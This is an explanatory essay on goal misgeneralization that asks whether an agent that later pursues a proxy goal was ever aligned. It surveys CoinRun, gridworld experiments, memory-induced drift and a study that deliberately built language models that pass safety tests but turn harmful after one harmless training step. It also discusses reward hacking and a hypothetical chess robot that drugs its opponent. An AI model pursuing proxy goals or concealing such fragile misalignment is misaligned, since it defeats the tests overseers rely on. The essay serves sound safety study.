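# Was a goal-misgeneralizing AI agent ever aligned before its circumstances changed?

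## Goal misgeneralization and the two verdicts

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent whose training rewarded the right thing competently pursues something else in new circumstances. An agent is aligned, roughly, when it pursues what its designers intended, and a goal-misgeneralizing agent looked aligned to everyone who watched it before its circumstances changed. Whether it really was aligned is disputed, and the answer affects how far a passed test can be trusted.

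In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, an arcade game in which a program generates each new level. The player starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make rewarded behavior more likely. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the attempt; nothing else earned a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin reliably.

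The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot, which had never happened during training. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as skillfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level, where the coin had been in training.

### What the agent learned and what it could have learned

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities for actions, for each picture of the game. A neural network computes the policy, and the network's *weights*, the numbers that training sets, determine what the policy is. A *distribution* is the range of situations an agent meets and how often each occurs. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training but could be anywhere in the test, which is a *distribution shift*. The *intended goal* was to reach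 the coin, and the *proxy goal*, which called for the same behavior in training, was to reach the right-hand end.

The reward was correct throughout, but it did not distinguish between these two goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action was the best one available in every training situation. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Training on another million levels of the same kind would not have removed either kind of function from the set. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that where training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce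 an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere.

When training is compatible with more than one goal, Langosco and colleagues attribute the goal an agent learns mostly to inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others. They expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. "Move right" seems to have been easier to learn than the intended goal.

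A proxy need not match the intended goal perfectly, either. In another of the team's experiments, an agent earned rewards for opening chests in mazes that held twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

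### How little variety it took

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

That result needs a baseline, because an agent with no interest in coins will still bump into some of them on its way right. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, which gives the miss rate for an agent that behaves as if the coin were not there. The agent that had only seen the coin at the right-hand end during training missed the moved coin slightly less often than this baseline predicts. The coin probably still had a small effect on its route, so "it learned to go right" is a fair but inexact summary of its behavior.

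The 2% figure does not apply to every game. The 2022 experiments tried no share between zero and 2%, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, later examined that gap in three simpler maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept running to the corner until roughly 10% of the training levels had the cheese somewhere else. A version of the keys-and-chests game needed about the same share. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough.

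They also proved that a few exceptions can fail to help. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward, with the total reward for each level scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues only the proxy falls short of the best possible reward by at most 1 on those levels and not at all on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Training is never perfect and stops within some distance ε of the best achievable average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at the proxy-pursuing policy. In the original CoinRun experiment α was zero, so even perfect training could have ended with an agent that runs right.

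### Two failures that look similar

An agent whose goal misgeneralizes remains competent in unfamiliar surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. If an agent instead stops doing anything sensible, Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. They illustrated the difference with paths on a grid. One policy had always found its target on the same square, and when the target moved, it walked straight to the old square. Another had memorized a single route, and from a new starting point it wandered at random. The researchers then calculated the probability that each set of paths came from something pursuing a goal rather than just reacting to the cell in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for the policy that walked to the old square and about 0.07 for the one that wandered. The researchers had constructed these paths by hand to fit the categories, and they concede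 that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, but it shows that the distinction can be defined precisely. The distinction matters in practice because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to bring about bad outcomes, which is more dangerous than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

Goal misgeneralization is also different from a badly chosen reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) contrast it with specification gaming, where the designers' specification contains a flaw they did not foresee. An agent that exploits such a flaw scores well while doing something nobody wanted. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly in the test by a reward that expressed exactly what its designers wanted. Real systems may be harder to sort, since a system can have both problems at once, as Bengio and colleagues (2025) point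 out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

Sometimes an agent's behavior isn't enough to classify it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training rewards fit both intentions, so the classification depends on which one the designers had.

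Laboratory study of the idea began with these experiments, although public discussion of related worries goes back at least to 2016. The experiments show that the failure can happen in small networks, each trained for about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, but they do not measure how often it happens in today's far larger systems. The pattern does carry over to language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A, and the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, but unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes alignment in general as an open scientific problem.

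### The verdicts on the CoinRun agent

Nobody disputes that the agent collected coins in training and ran past them in the test, with no further training in between. The disagreement is over how to describe the agent before the coin moved.

According to the *retrospective verdict*, the CoinRun agent was misaligned all along, and moving the coin revealed this. According to the *indexed verdict*, the agent was aligned on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end and misaligned on levels where it was elsewhere. A third answer is that, before the coin moved, there was no fact about whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the right-hand end.

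Both verdicts appear in the literature, often in passing and without argument. Bengio and colleagues write that the CoinRun agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level, which is the retrospective verdict. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization as a policy achieving the intended objectives within the training distribution and pursuing a different objective at deployment, which suggests the indexed verdict. A reader of both texts could easily miss that they describe the agent's past differently.

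*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives some support to the answer that there was no fact of the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure is only a measure of how well a chosen model fits the system. One reason they give is that goals can be specified at different levels of detail. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a single run through the maze fits all three. The CoinRun agent's training record likewise fits more than one goal. But if the argument succeeds, it also applies after the coin is moved, when most observers are happy to say that the agent is heading for the right-hand end. Anyone who thinks there was a fact about the agent's goal after the move but not before it has to explain the difference.

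There is also evidence that behavior in untried situations is less arbitrary than this answer might suggest. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, then gave each agent choices between 276 pairs of objects. Although training had placed almost no constraint on these choices, a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from an early stage of training also left traces after a later stage had rewarded something else. Agents like these have fairly orderly dispositions before anyone tests them. Rajcic and Søgaard would say that whether an orderly disposition amounts to a goal still depends on the model one uses to interpret it.

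### What depends on the answer

Suppose a developer tested the CoinRun agent on a thousand new levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and it collected every coin. An agent that sought coins and an agent that ran right would have passed equally easily, so the result could not favor either hypothesis. On the retrospective verdict, the test was therefore evidence of competence but not of alignment. On the indexed verdict, it was good evidence of alignment, but only for levels like those in the test. If there was no fact about the agent's goal, the test showed only how the agent behaves on such levels.

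The choice of verdict also affects what the developer may certify. If the retrospective verdict is right, "This agent is aligned" was false when the developer signed it. If the indexed verdict is right, the statement could have been true, provided it named the levels it covered. A developer who thinks there was no fact about the agent's goal should certify only that the agent collects the coin on levels of a stated kind.

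The two verdicts also differ on how much of the agent's earlier work needs review once someone notices a problem. This hardly matters for CoinRun, where the coins are either collected or not, but it would matter for an agent that had spent a year sorting insurance claims. On the retrospective verdict, the agent pursued the wrong goal all year, so a reviewer should search the old files for claims on which the intended goal and the proxy goal would lead to different decisions. The indexed verdict lets the reviewer check just the claims that arrived after the circumstances changed, but only if the earlier claims were all of the kind on which the agent had proved reliable.

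## Establish what changed: the situations, the weights or both

The reviewer of those insurance claims needs to know whether the agent's weights changed between the early claims and the late ones before reaching a verdict. If the developer retrained the agent in between, "it became misaligned" may describe an ordinary change in the agent, as when a clock begins to run slow. If only the claims changed, the sentence must mean something else, and it may not be true.

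A developer can tell whether a model's weights changed by comparing the weight files from before and after, but outsiders often cannot. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a developer usually trains a language model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it, and the model learns nothing from its users until the next version. But the essay acknowledges that there is little transparency about how often developers update their models. Someone who sees a commercial model behave in a new way may therefore be unable to tell whether the model or the situation changed.

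### A frozen policy in new situations

The CoinRun agent's policy was frozen when the coin moved. The network would have produced the same action probabilities for any given picture of the game before and after the move, but the pictures it received were different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change and Inconsistency* defines a *Cambridge change* in a thing as a change in the descriptions that are true of it. Peter Geach seems to have coined the phrase in 1969, after the Cambridge philosophers who used the idea. It covers ordinary changes, such as a change of color, but also changes that leave the thing itself as it was. For example, a man becomes a brother when his mother has a second son, though his height, memories and character stay the same. The Theopolis Institute's essay *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008) gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died,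 which changed her relation to him but did not change her in herself.

Geach held that a thing really changes only when it changes intrinsically, that is, in what it is like in itself. Paul Helm went further in 1975 and argued that Xanthippe's becoming a widow when Socrates died was not even an event. Weberman disagrees with Geach in *Cambridge changes revisited* and argues that some relational changes are genuine changes in the object, at least for things, such as social phenomena, that we identify by properties that do not reduce to physical ones.

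Whether a frozen policy can stop being aligned depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that the agent does what its designers intended in the situations it currently meets, a frozen policy can lose alignment when those situations change, just as someone can stop being married because their spouse dies. If it means that the agent is disposed to go for the coin wherever the coin is, alignment is intrinsic to the policy, as height is to a person, and a frozen policy that lacks it now never had it. So even if the weights stayed the same, we can conclude that a misaligned agent was never aligned only if alignment is intrinsic.

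If a policy's weights are frozen, anyone who gives the indexed verdict must index it to a distribution, not to a time. Suppose the researchers had run two copies of the CoinRun network at the same moment, one on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and one on levels with the coin elsewhere. The first copy would have collected its coins, and the second would have run past its coins. The weights and the time are the same for both, so only the levels can explain the difference. "Aligned until March" is therefore at best shorthand for "aligned on the claims that arrived until March".

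An agent can also cause its own distribution shift. In Monster Gridworld, an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it without a shield. One agent was trained on attempts of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. When it then ran for 200 steps with its weights fixed, it often destroyed all the monsters, and afterwards it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step attempts, which had experienced a world without monsters, did not make this mistake.

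### Fixed weights and a growing memory

Many language-model agents fall between a frozen policy and one that keeps learning. Their weights are fixed, but they save notes on past tasks and read them later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) treats such notes as the trainable external state of a frozen agent, so experience improves the notes instead of the weights.

Notes can also make behavior worse. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios in which an agent's memory contained a preference, such as cost-consciousness or impatience, that did not apply to the task. In all eight models they tested, the preference altered the settings the agent chose for a software tool. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so the difference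 must come from the memory.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared an agent without memory to the same agent with strategies distilled from its earlier work, and found that accumulated experience can erode safety training. This experience can also lead an agent to exploit simple rules that happened to go with past success, which is much like acquiring a proxy goal through notes. The decline can be sudden. One self-evolving agent in the study stayed safe for dozens of rounds before its safety collapsed at round 60.

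Whether such an agent has changed depends on what counts as part of it. If the agent is only the network, its notes are part of its input, and the case is the same as CoinRun. If the agent is the network together with its notes, which is probably what a customer means by "my assistant", the agent itself has changed.

The same change can be described mathematically as new input or as new weights, so mathematics alone does not settle where the boundary between them lies. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a basic building block of language models, an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Running the block with some context is equivalent to running it without that context after a small update to the feedforward network's weights.

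A change stored in notes still differs in practice from a change in the weights, because deleting the notes undoes it. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. An investigator can therefore clear the memory and repeat the task. If the bad behavior disappears, the weights alone were not enough to produce it.

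### An agent that keeps learning

When an agent keeps learning during use, its weights change as it works, and its new behavior may change its surroundings too. Both happen in Tree Gridworld, another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns a point for each tree it chops. It learns continuously, without separate attempts or resets, from experience the researchers collected in 256 copies of the grid at once.

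When fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears with probability

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11),

where n is the number of trees left and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees left, r is about 0.29, and with one tree left it is about 0.09. With none left, the logarithm is zero and r drops to one in a million. The best long-run policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce, and above all to spare the last one.

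The researchers marked four points, A to D, in a typical run. At point A the policy was still random and rarely chopped anything, so the grids usually held all ten trees. No interesting goal fitted this behavior. The agent then got better at chopping, and its reward rose to a first peak just before point B. Until then, more chopping always meant more reward, so the agent's experience fitted the intended goal of chopping sustainably, the proxy goal of chopping as fast as possible, and a range of goals in between.

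At point B the two goals began to require different behaviour. The agent kept chopping when only one to three trees remained and cleared most of the grids, which fitted the proxy goal but not the intended one. A long period of almost no reward followed. By point C the agent had learned to leave the last few trees alone, which no longer fitted the proxy goal, and both the trees and the reward began to recover. By point D its behaviour fitted the intended goal well. It hardly chopped unless at least seven trees were standing, and the grids usually held between six and nine.

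Besides observing what happened in the grids, the researchers took policies from various stages of training and ran each one separately with every number of trees from one to ten, replacing felled trees immediately. They scored the results on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches a policy that always goes for trees. The tests did not exactly match real conditions, because the trees were placed at random, while the trees that survive in a long run tend to be far from the agent. But the method lets an investigator compare different weights in the same situations. If the later weights fail where the earlier ones would have succeeded, the agent itself got worse. If both fail, the change in the weights did not cause the failure, and the case is like that of a frozen policy.

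By this standard, the Tree Gridworld agent became misaligned. The random policy at point A had no particular tendency to fell the last trees, but the policy at point B did. The agent must have acquired that tendency before the trees ran out, while its reward was still rising or near its peak. It was therefore not misaligned from the start of training, but the particular weights it had at the peak may already have been misaligned.

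### Every action as a test

An agent that never stops learning can still misgeneralize its goal, even though it has no separate test phase. *Goal Misgeneralization* counts all the agent's experience up to a given moment as its training data. When the agent acts at step t, earlier experience has already fixed its weights, and the situation at step t has not yet affected them. The agent is in the same position as one trained for t − 1 steps and then deployed. If the new situation is the first in which two goals call for different actions, the agent may pursue the wrong one, and learning can only correct what it does next. This description fits Tree Gridworld almost exactly, because each running copy of the agent fetched new weights every 128 steps and kept its policy fixed in between.

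Correcting an agent after it has done damage still helps a great deal when the damage is reversible, and the Tree Gridworld agent did eventually recover. But it could recover only because new trees had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on an empty grid. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent still felled every tree and never recovered.

The argument divides a learning agent into a series of frozen policies, and the dispute over CoinRun arises for each of them. Continual learning therefore does not remove the problem, but it may still affect the verdict, because one policy in the series may have been misaligned before anyone noticed even if an earlier one was not.

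Commercial systems could drift in the same way. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request, and over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less. The safety evaluation from before its release no longer describes it, even though nobody attacked it. According to the essay, leading models were still quite far from learning continually at scale in January 2026.

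### An update after approval

In the remaining case, the reverse of CoinRun, the situations stay the same and the weights change. A developer tests and approves a model, and then someone trains it a little further on harmless data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that tests of the original model's behavior cannot guarantee that a safe model will stay safe after such training.

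They begin with a set O of forbidden pairs, each a query and a response that the model must not give to it. A model is *statically aligned* if it gives none of these responses. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts a model's weights in the direction that reduces error. A model is *robustly aligned* for a set of update data V if it is statically aligned and remains so after one gradient descent step of any size on V. Whatever O and V are, static alignment does not imply robust alignment. No black-box test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries.

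The proof relies on different weights being able to compute the same function. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2 computes the same function as one that multiplies it by 60 and then by 0.1, so no black-box test can tell them apart before further training. Suppose both models then take one training step toward an output of 5 on an input of 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The first model's output moves from 6 to 5.87, while the second's drops from 6 to about −30.

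In the full proof, the network's last layer is a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. Replacing these with W₂A and A⁻¹W₁, where A is an invertible matrix, doesn't change any output, because A cancels out. But A affects the gradient, and a suitable A makes one step on V produce any chosen forbidden response. Bakman and colleagues state in a short summary of the work that, with h hidden units, a single step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden responses.

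The theorem assumes that a robustly aligned network exists. The proof covers networks with a single numerical output, at least two hidden units and squared-error loss, where the update changes only the last two layers. Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to many other loss functions. The network must make some error on the update data, since otherwise the update would change nothing. To exclude geometric coincidences, the theorem also requires that the forbidden query not be orthogonal to the error-weighted sum of the update inputs, and that W₁ not map the query and that sum onto the same line.

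This result shows only that a well-behaved network can have a fragile twin. Ordinary training might never produce one. Requiring robustness at every step size is also strict, since a large enough step can ruin a healthy model. In the experiments, the ordinary Mistral model broke down after one step at the largest size tested.

To find out whether language models can be this fragile, the researchers made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They simultaneously trained each model to behave well with its current weights and badly with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

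The altered Llama responded safely to 95.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard safety test, before the update and to 8.5% after one step. The unaltered Llama's rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%. The altered Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% as it began to give dishonest answers, and its score for revealing supposedly forgotten information rose from 0 to 1. The altered Mistral's safety score on AdvBench fell from 94.8% to 4.4%.

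Other Alpaca examples also triggered the failure, and examples from a different instruction collection mostly did too. School mathematics problems barely did, leaving the altered Llama at 92.3% on AdvBench. But when the researchers prepared and updated a model with steps ten times larger, mathematics problems raised the average harmfulness of its AdvBench responses from 1.03 to 4.85 on a five-point scale. Longer training on harmless data did not repair the damage. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the altered Llama still responded safely to only 18.5% of the requests.

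Bakman and colleagues do not claim that models like these commonly arise by accident, though they think milder versions may. Their models are also not examples of goal misgeneralization, because the researchers deliberately trained them to fail. But the work shows that a model's past behavior can give no indication of how it will behave after further training. If alignment depends only on what a model would do with its present weights, the altered Llama could have been aligned before the update and certainly was not afterwards, so it would be literally true to say that it became misaligned.

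Something was wrong with the altered Llama from the start, but it was a different problem from the CoinRun agent's. The CoinRun agent would have run past a moved coin without any further training, whereas the altered Llama would have kept refusing most harmful requests as long as nobody updated it. Calling it misaligned all along because of its fragility requires a definition of alignment that covers how a model's weights would respond to training.

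### The verdicts each case leaves open

| Case | What changed | Verdicts still open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Situations only | Retrospective; indexed to a distribution; no fact about the earlier goal |
| Fixed weights, growing memory | Situations and stored notes | The same as for a frozen policy if the agent is the network alone; also indexed to a time if the notes are part of the agent |
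| Continued learning | Weights, and often situations | Indexed to a time, if earlier and later weights behave differently in the same situations; for any one set of weights, the same as for a frozen policy |
| Update after approval, same situations | Weights only | Indexed to a time; retrospective only if the earlier weights already failed by the chosen definition, or if it covers responses to training |

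## Find what the definition of alignment commits to

If an agent's policy stayed fixed and only its situation changed, whether it was ever aligned depends on what "aligned" means. Many definitions are at least partly behavioral. They define alignment by what an agent does or would do, whatever its inner workings. But what an agent does can differ from what it would do in other situations. The CoinRun agent reliably collected its coins in training and generally ran past them in the test. Throughout training, it would also have run past them if anyone had moved them. We can't apply a behavioral definition to this agent until we specify which of these facts count.

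### Four ways to count behavior

Let x be a situation, which for CoinRun is one whole level, and let π be the agent's policy. Let b(π, x) be 1 if an agent with policy π behaves badly in x, and 0 otherwise. In CoinRun, behaving badly can mean reaching the end of the level without the coin. Langosco and colleagues measured goal misgeneralization this way and counted dying or getting stuck separately, as a capability failure.

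"The agent does not behave badly" can then mean at least four things:

- On the *record reading*, the agent did nothing bad in the recorded period: b(π, x) = 0 for every x in R, where R holds the situations on record.
- On the *rate reading*, the agent behaves badly at most rarely on a named distribution D: Pr[b(π, x) = 1] ≤ δ when x comes from D.
- On the *lifetime reading*, the agent does nothing bad in any situation it ever actually meets: b(π, x) = 0 for every x in L, where L runs from its first situation to its last.
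- On the *possible-inputs reading*, the agent would do nothing bad anywhere in a specified set S of possible situations, whether or not it ever meets them: b(π, x) = 0 for every x in S.

An agent that passes on the lifetime reading also passes on the record reading, because the record is part of the lifetime. If S contains everything the agent will meet, an agent that passes on the possible-inputs reading also passes on the lifetime reading. Unlike the others, the rate reading allows some bad behavior and gives common situations more weight than rare ones.

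These formulas assume that an agent always does the same thing in the same situation. Many policies instead assign probabilities to actions, so an agent may take the coin on one attempt and miss it on the next. The record and lifetime readings can use what the agent did. The possible-inputs reading covers situations that never arise, so it must use a probability and require that the chance of bad behavior be at most some small ε for every x in S. This is stricter than requiring a small δ in the rate reading. Because δ limits only the average, an agent that always fails in a very rare situation can still satisfy the rate reading.

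Someone also has to choose S, and there is no obvious limit to what it should include. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user usually met friends in restaurants. When the pandemic arrives, the assistant keeps booking restaurants, even though it knows the user now prefers video calls. On the possible-inputs reading, whether the assistant was already misaligned before the pandemic depends on whether S includes pandemics. Many other features of the world also stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major world war.

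The readings can disagree about real networks. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore generalize differently. If the training data are the whole record, both networks may count as aligned on the record reading while only one does on the possible-inputs reading.

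### The CoinRun agent on each reading

| Reading | Before the coin moved | After the coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Aligned, because the record held only training levels | Misaligned, because the record now includes the test |
| Rate, with a small δ | Aligned if D is the training levels; misaligned if D places coins at random | The same |
| Lifetime | Misaligned, because the test was still to come | Misaligned |
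| Possible inputs | Misaligned if S includes levels with the coin elsewhere; aligned if S includes only levels like those in training | The same |

The verdict changes over time only on the record reading, because the agent's record changed while its weights stayed the same. The agent could also easily meet that reading's standard in training, where the coin was at the end of the level and the agent could hardly reach the end without getting it.

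The rate reading gives the indexed verdict, because it judges the agent relative to a distribution. It also applies to distributions that mix levels where the coin has moved with levels where it hasn't. Suppose the agent misses the coin on 80% of the levels where it has moved, behaves well on the rest, and the moved-coin levels make up a share p of D. Its rate of bad behavior is then 0.8p. If δ is 1%, the agent counts as aligned when p is at most 1.25%, even though it fails on most of the levels where the two goals differ.

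Under the possible-inputs reading, the agent was misaligned from the start if S includes levels with moved coins. If S excludes those levels, the agent counts as aligned even while it is running past a coin in one of them. Under the lifetime reading, the agent was also misaligned from the start, but only because it later met levels with moved coins. It would have counted as aligned if the researchers had canceled the test.

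### Two copies with the same weights

Suppose a developer runs two identical copies of the CoinRun network on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. After a month, the developer retires one copy. A week later, coins begin to appear in random places, and the copy still in use starts missing them.

On the lifetime reading, whether an agent is aligned now depends on what it will encounter later. The retired copy was aligned, since it did well on every level it ever met. The surviving copy was misaligned, even during the month when both copies were collecting every coin. Nobody could have told them apart that month by examining their weights or testing them, because the copies were identical. If the developer drew lots to decide which copy to retire, the draw also decided which copy had been aligned.

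The possible-inputs reading gives both copies the same verdict, because its formula contains only π and S, which are the same for both. The rate reading also gives them the same verdict, provided D is the same for both. If the developer judges each copy on the levels it actually received, the verdicts may differ, but they are then about different distributions. On the record reading, the copies are equally aligned until the survivor misses its first coin.

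A description can coherently depend on the future in this way. For example, a life jacket with a torn seam never lets its wearer sink if nobody ever wears it in the water. That may matter to someone forecasting harm, since a fault that nothing triggers does no damage, but anyone who wants to know what the life jacket itself is like needs to know about the seam.

### An agent that "doesn't take" bad actions

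Published definitions often contain a verb that allows any of these readings. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, calls an agent *impact aligned* if it "doesn't take" actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The present tense is ambiguous, as in "this dog doesn't bite". The owner may mean that the dog has never bitten anyone, that it very rarely bites, or that it would not bite even if a child pulled its tail. The phrase "would judge" does not resolve the ambiguity, because it concerns how people would react to the agent's actions, not which of its actions count.

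Hubinger's *intent alignment* concerns the agent's *behavioral objective*, the goal it appears to pursue. Formally, this is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by inferring a reward function that explains the agent's behavior. An agent is intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioral objective would be impact aligned.

For CoinRun, the result depends on which levels the agent's behavior is taken from, and the definition does not specify them. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, even unlimited data fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". These data do not determine whether the agent is intent aligned, because the best policy for the first goal collects the coin wherever it is, while the best policy for the second may leave it behind. If the data come from levels where the coin has moved, "reach the end" fits much better, and the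 agent is not intent aligned.

*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* says that defining intent alignment by the behavioral objective makes it a fact about the system's actual impact, because one finds that objective by looking at what the system actually accomplishes. This suggests the lifetime reading. But the paper also says that the word "behavioral" is clearly meant to imply generalization, which suggests that untried situations count as well.

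### Inputs the model receives and inputs it could receive

Readers raised much the same question about another definition in Hubinger's post. Hubinger calls an objective function *outer aligned* if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. One reader asked which distribution the infinite data came from. Hubinger added a footnote explaining that the model should perform optimally on all the data it ever encounters.

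A reader replied that this must mean all the data the model *could* ever encounter. Otherwise the model could just memorize the right answers, since it would encounter only finitely many inputs. Hubinger disagreed. He replied that a condition on everything the model could encounter was stronger than necessary and harder to define, because it relied on a counterfactual. He thought it was enough for the model to give the best answer to every input it actually received, including those after deployment.

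This clearly favors actual inputs over possible ones. Another participant objected that a model that had memorized the answers would score perfectly but would not, intuitively, be intent aligned. If such a model never counts as intent aligned, no objective function can be outer aligned, because memorizing is always one way to score perfectly. Hubinger's reply concerned outer alignment, so it does not settle what "doesn't take" means in the definition of impact alignment, though it makes the lifetime reading the more natural guess.

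The amount of data from both training and deployment could grow without limit while the share from deployment shrinks to zero. Suppose an agent meets n levels with the coin at the end and √n levels with the coin elsewhere, and misses the coin in all of the latter. Its failure rate is √n/(n + √n) = 1/(√n + 1), which is 1% when n is 9,801 and approaches zero as n grows. Yet the number of missed coins, √n, grows without limit. For any δ above zero, this agent therefore eventually passes on the rate reading but never on the lifetime reading.

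The reply was that averages cause this problem only in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, a perfect score requires the right answer on every example, however rare.

### An agent that becomes more capable

A definition may also have to specify how capable we should imagine the agent to be. Under an earlier version of Hubinger's definition, an agent was intent aligned if its behavioral objective was aligned with humans. A reader asked what it would mean for an objective to be aligned, and gave the example of a robot that tries to beat someone at chess. A weak robot might seem aligned because it only looks for good moves, but a more capable robot with the same objective might work out how to drug its opponent's tea.

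The reader asked whether the definition covered only the abilities and circumstances the agent would actually have, or any degree of power. Hubinger first pointed to the definition of outer alignment, but someone noticed that this made the two definitions refer to each other. The revised definition refers to the best possible policy for the behavioral objective, which Hubinger explains as what the agent would do if it never made mistakes.

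Under the revised definition, the weak chess robot was never intent aligned if drugging the tea is part of the best policy for winning. It may still have been impact aligned until it became strong enough to do harm. Whether the robot was ever aligned therefore depends on which of the page's two definitions is used. The CoinRun agent is a simpler case because getting better at reaching the right-hand end would not make it seek the coin.

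*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, rejects this way of idealizing an agent. Carlsmith doubts that there is generally a fact about what an arbitrarily capable version of an agent would do, and jokes that there is no single "omnipotent Joe". His definitions depend on how the actual system responds with the capabilities it has. He suggests that anyone asking whether alignment would survive an increase in capability should name a particular process of improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining.

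### Full and practical alignment

The same report contains the clearest published statement of the choice between possible and actual inputs. A system is *fully aligned* if no physically possible input would lead it into misaligned behavior, which is the possible-inputs reading with a vast S. It is *practically aligned* if none of the inputs "it will in fact receive" does, which is the lifetime reading.

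In one of Carlsmith's examples, the designers of an AI system for an electrical grid intend it to supply power to two towns. Because of a problem with its objectives, it supplies only one of them during certain kinds of storm. Such storms are physically possible, so the system was never fully aligned, but if none ever comes, it is practically aligned for as long as it runs.

Carlsmith's set of possible inputs is very large. It includes a report that an asteroid, a nuclear bomb and a bolt of lightning hit a particular bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, because that is physically possible. But it includes only information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Direct changes to the weights do not count, just as a soldier's loyalty need not withstand brain surgery. On this definition, the altered Llama model that Bakman and colleagues built did not fall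 short of full alignment merely because one more training step would ruin it.

A fully aligned system does not have to complete its task on every input. It may shut itself down or ask for guidance when it receives an input its designers never planned for. A CoinRun agent that stopped whenever the coin was in an unfamiliar place would collect fewer coins, but that would not make it misaligned.

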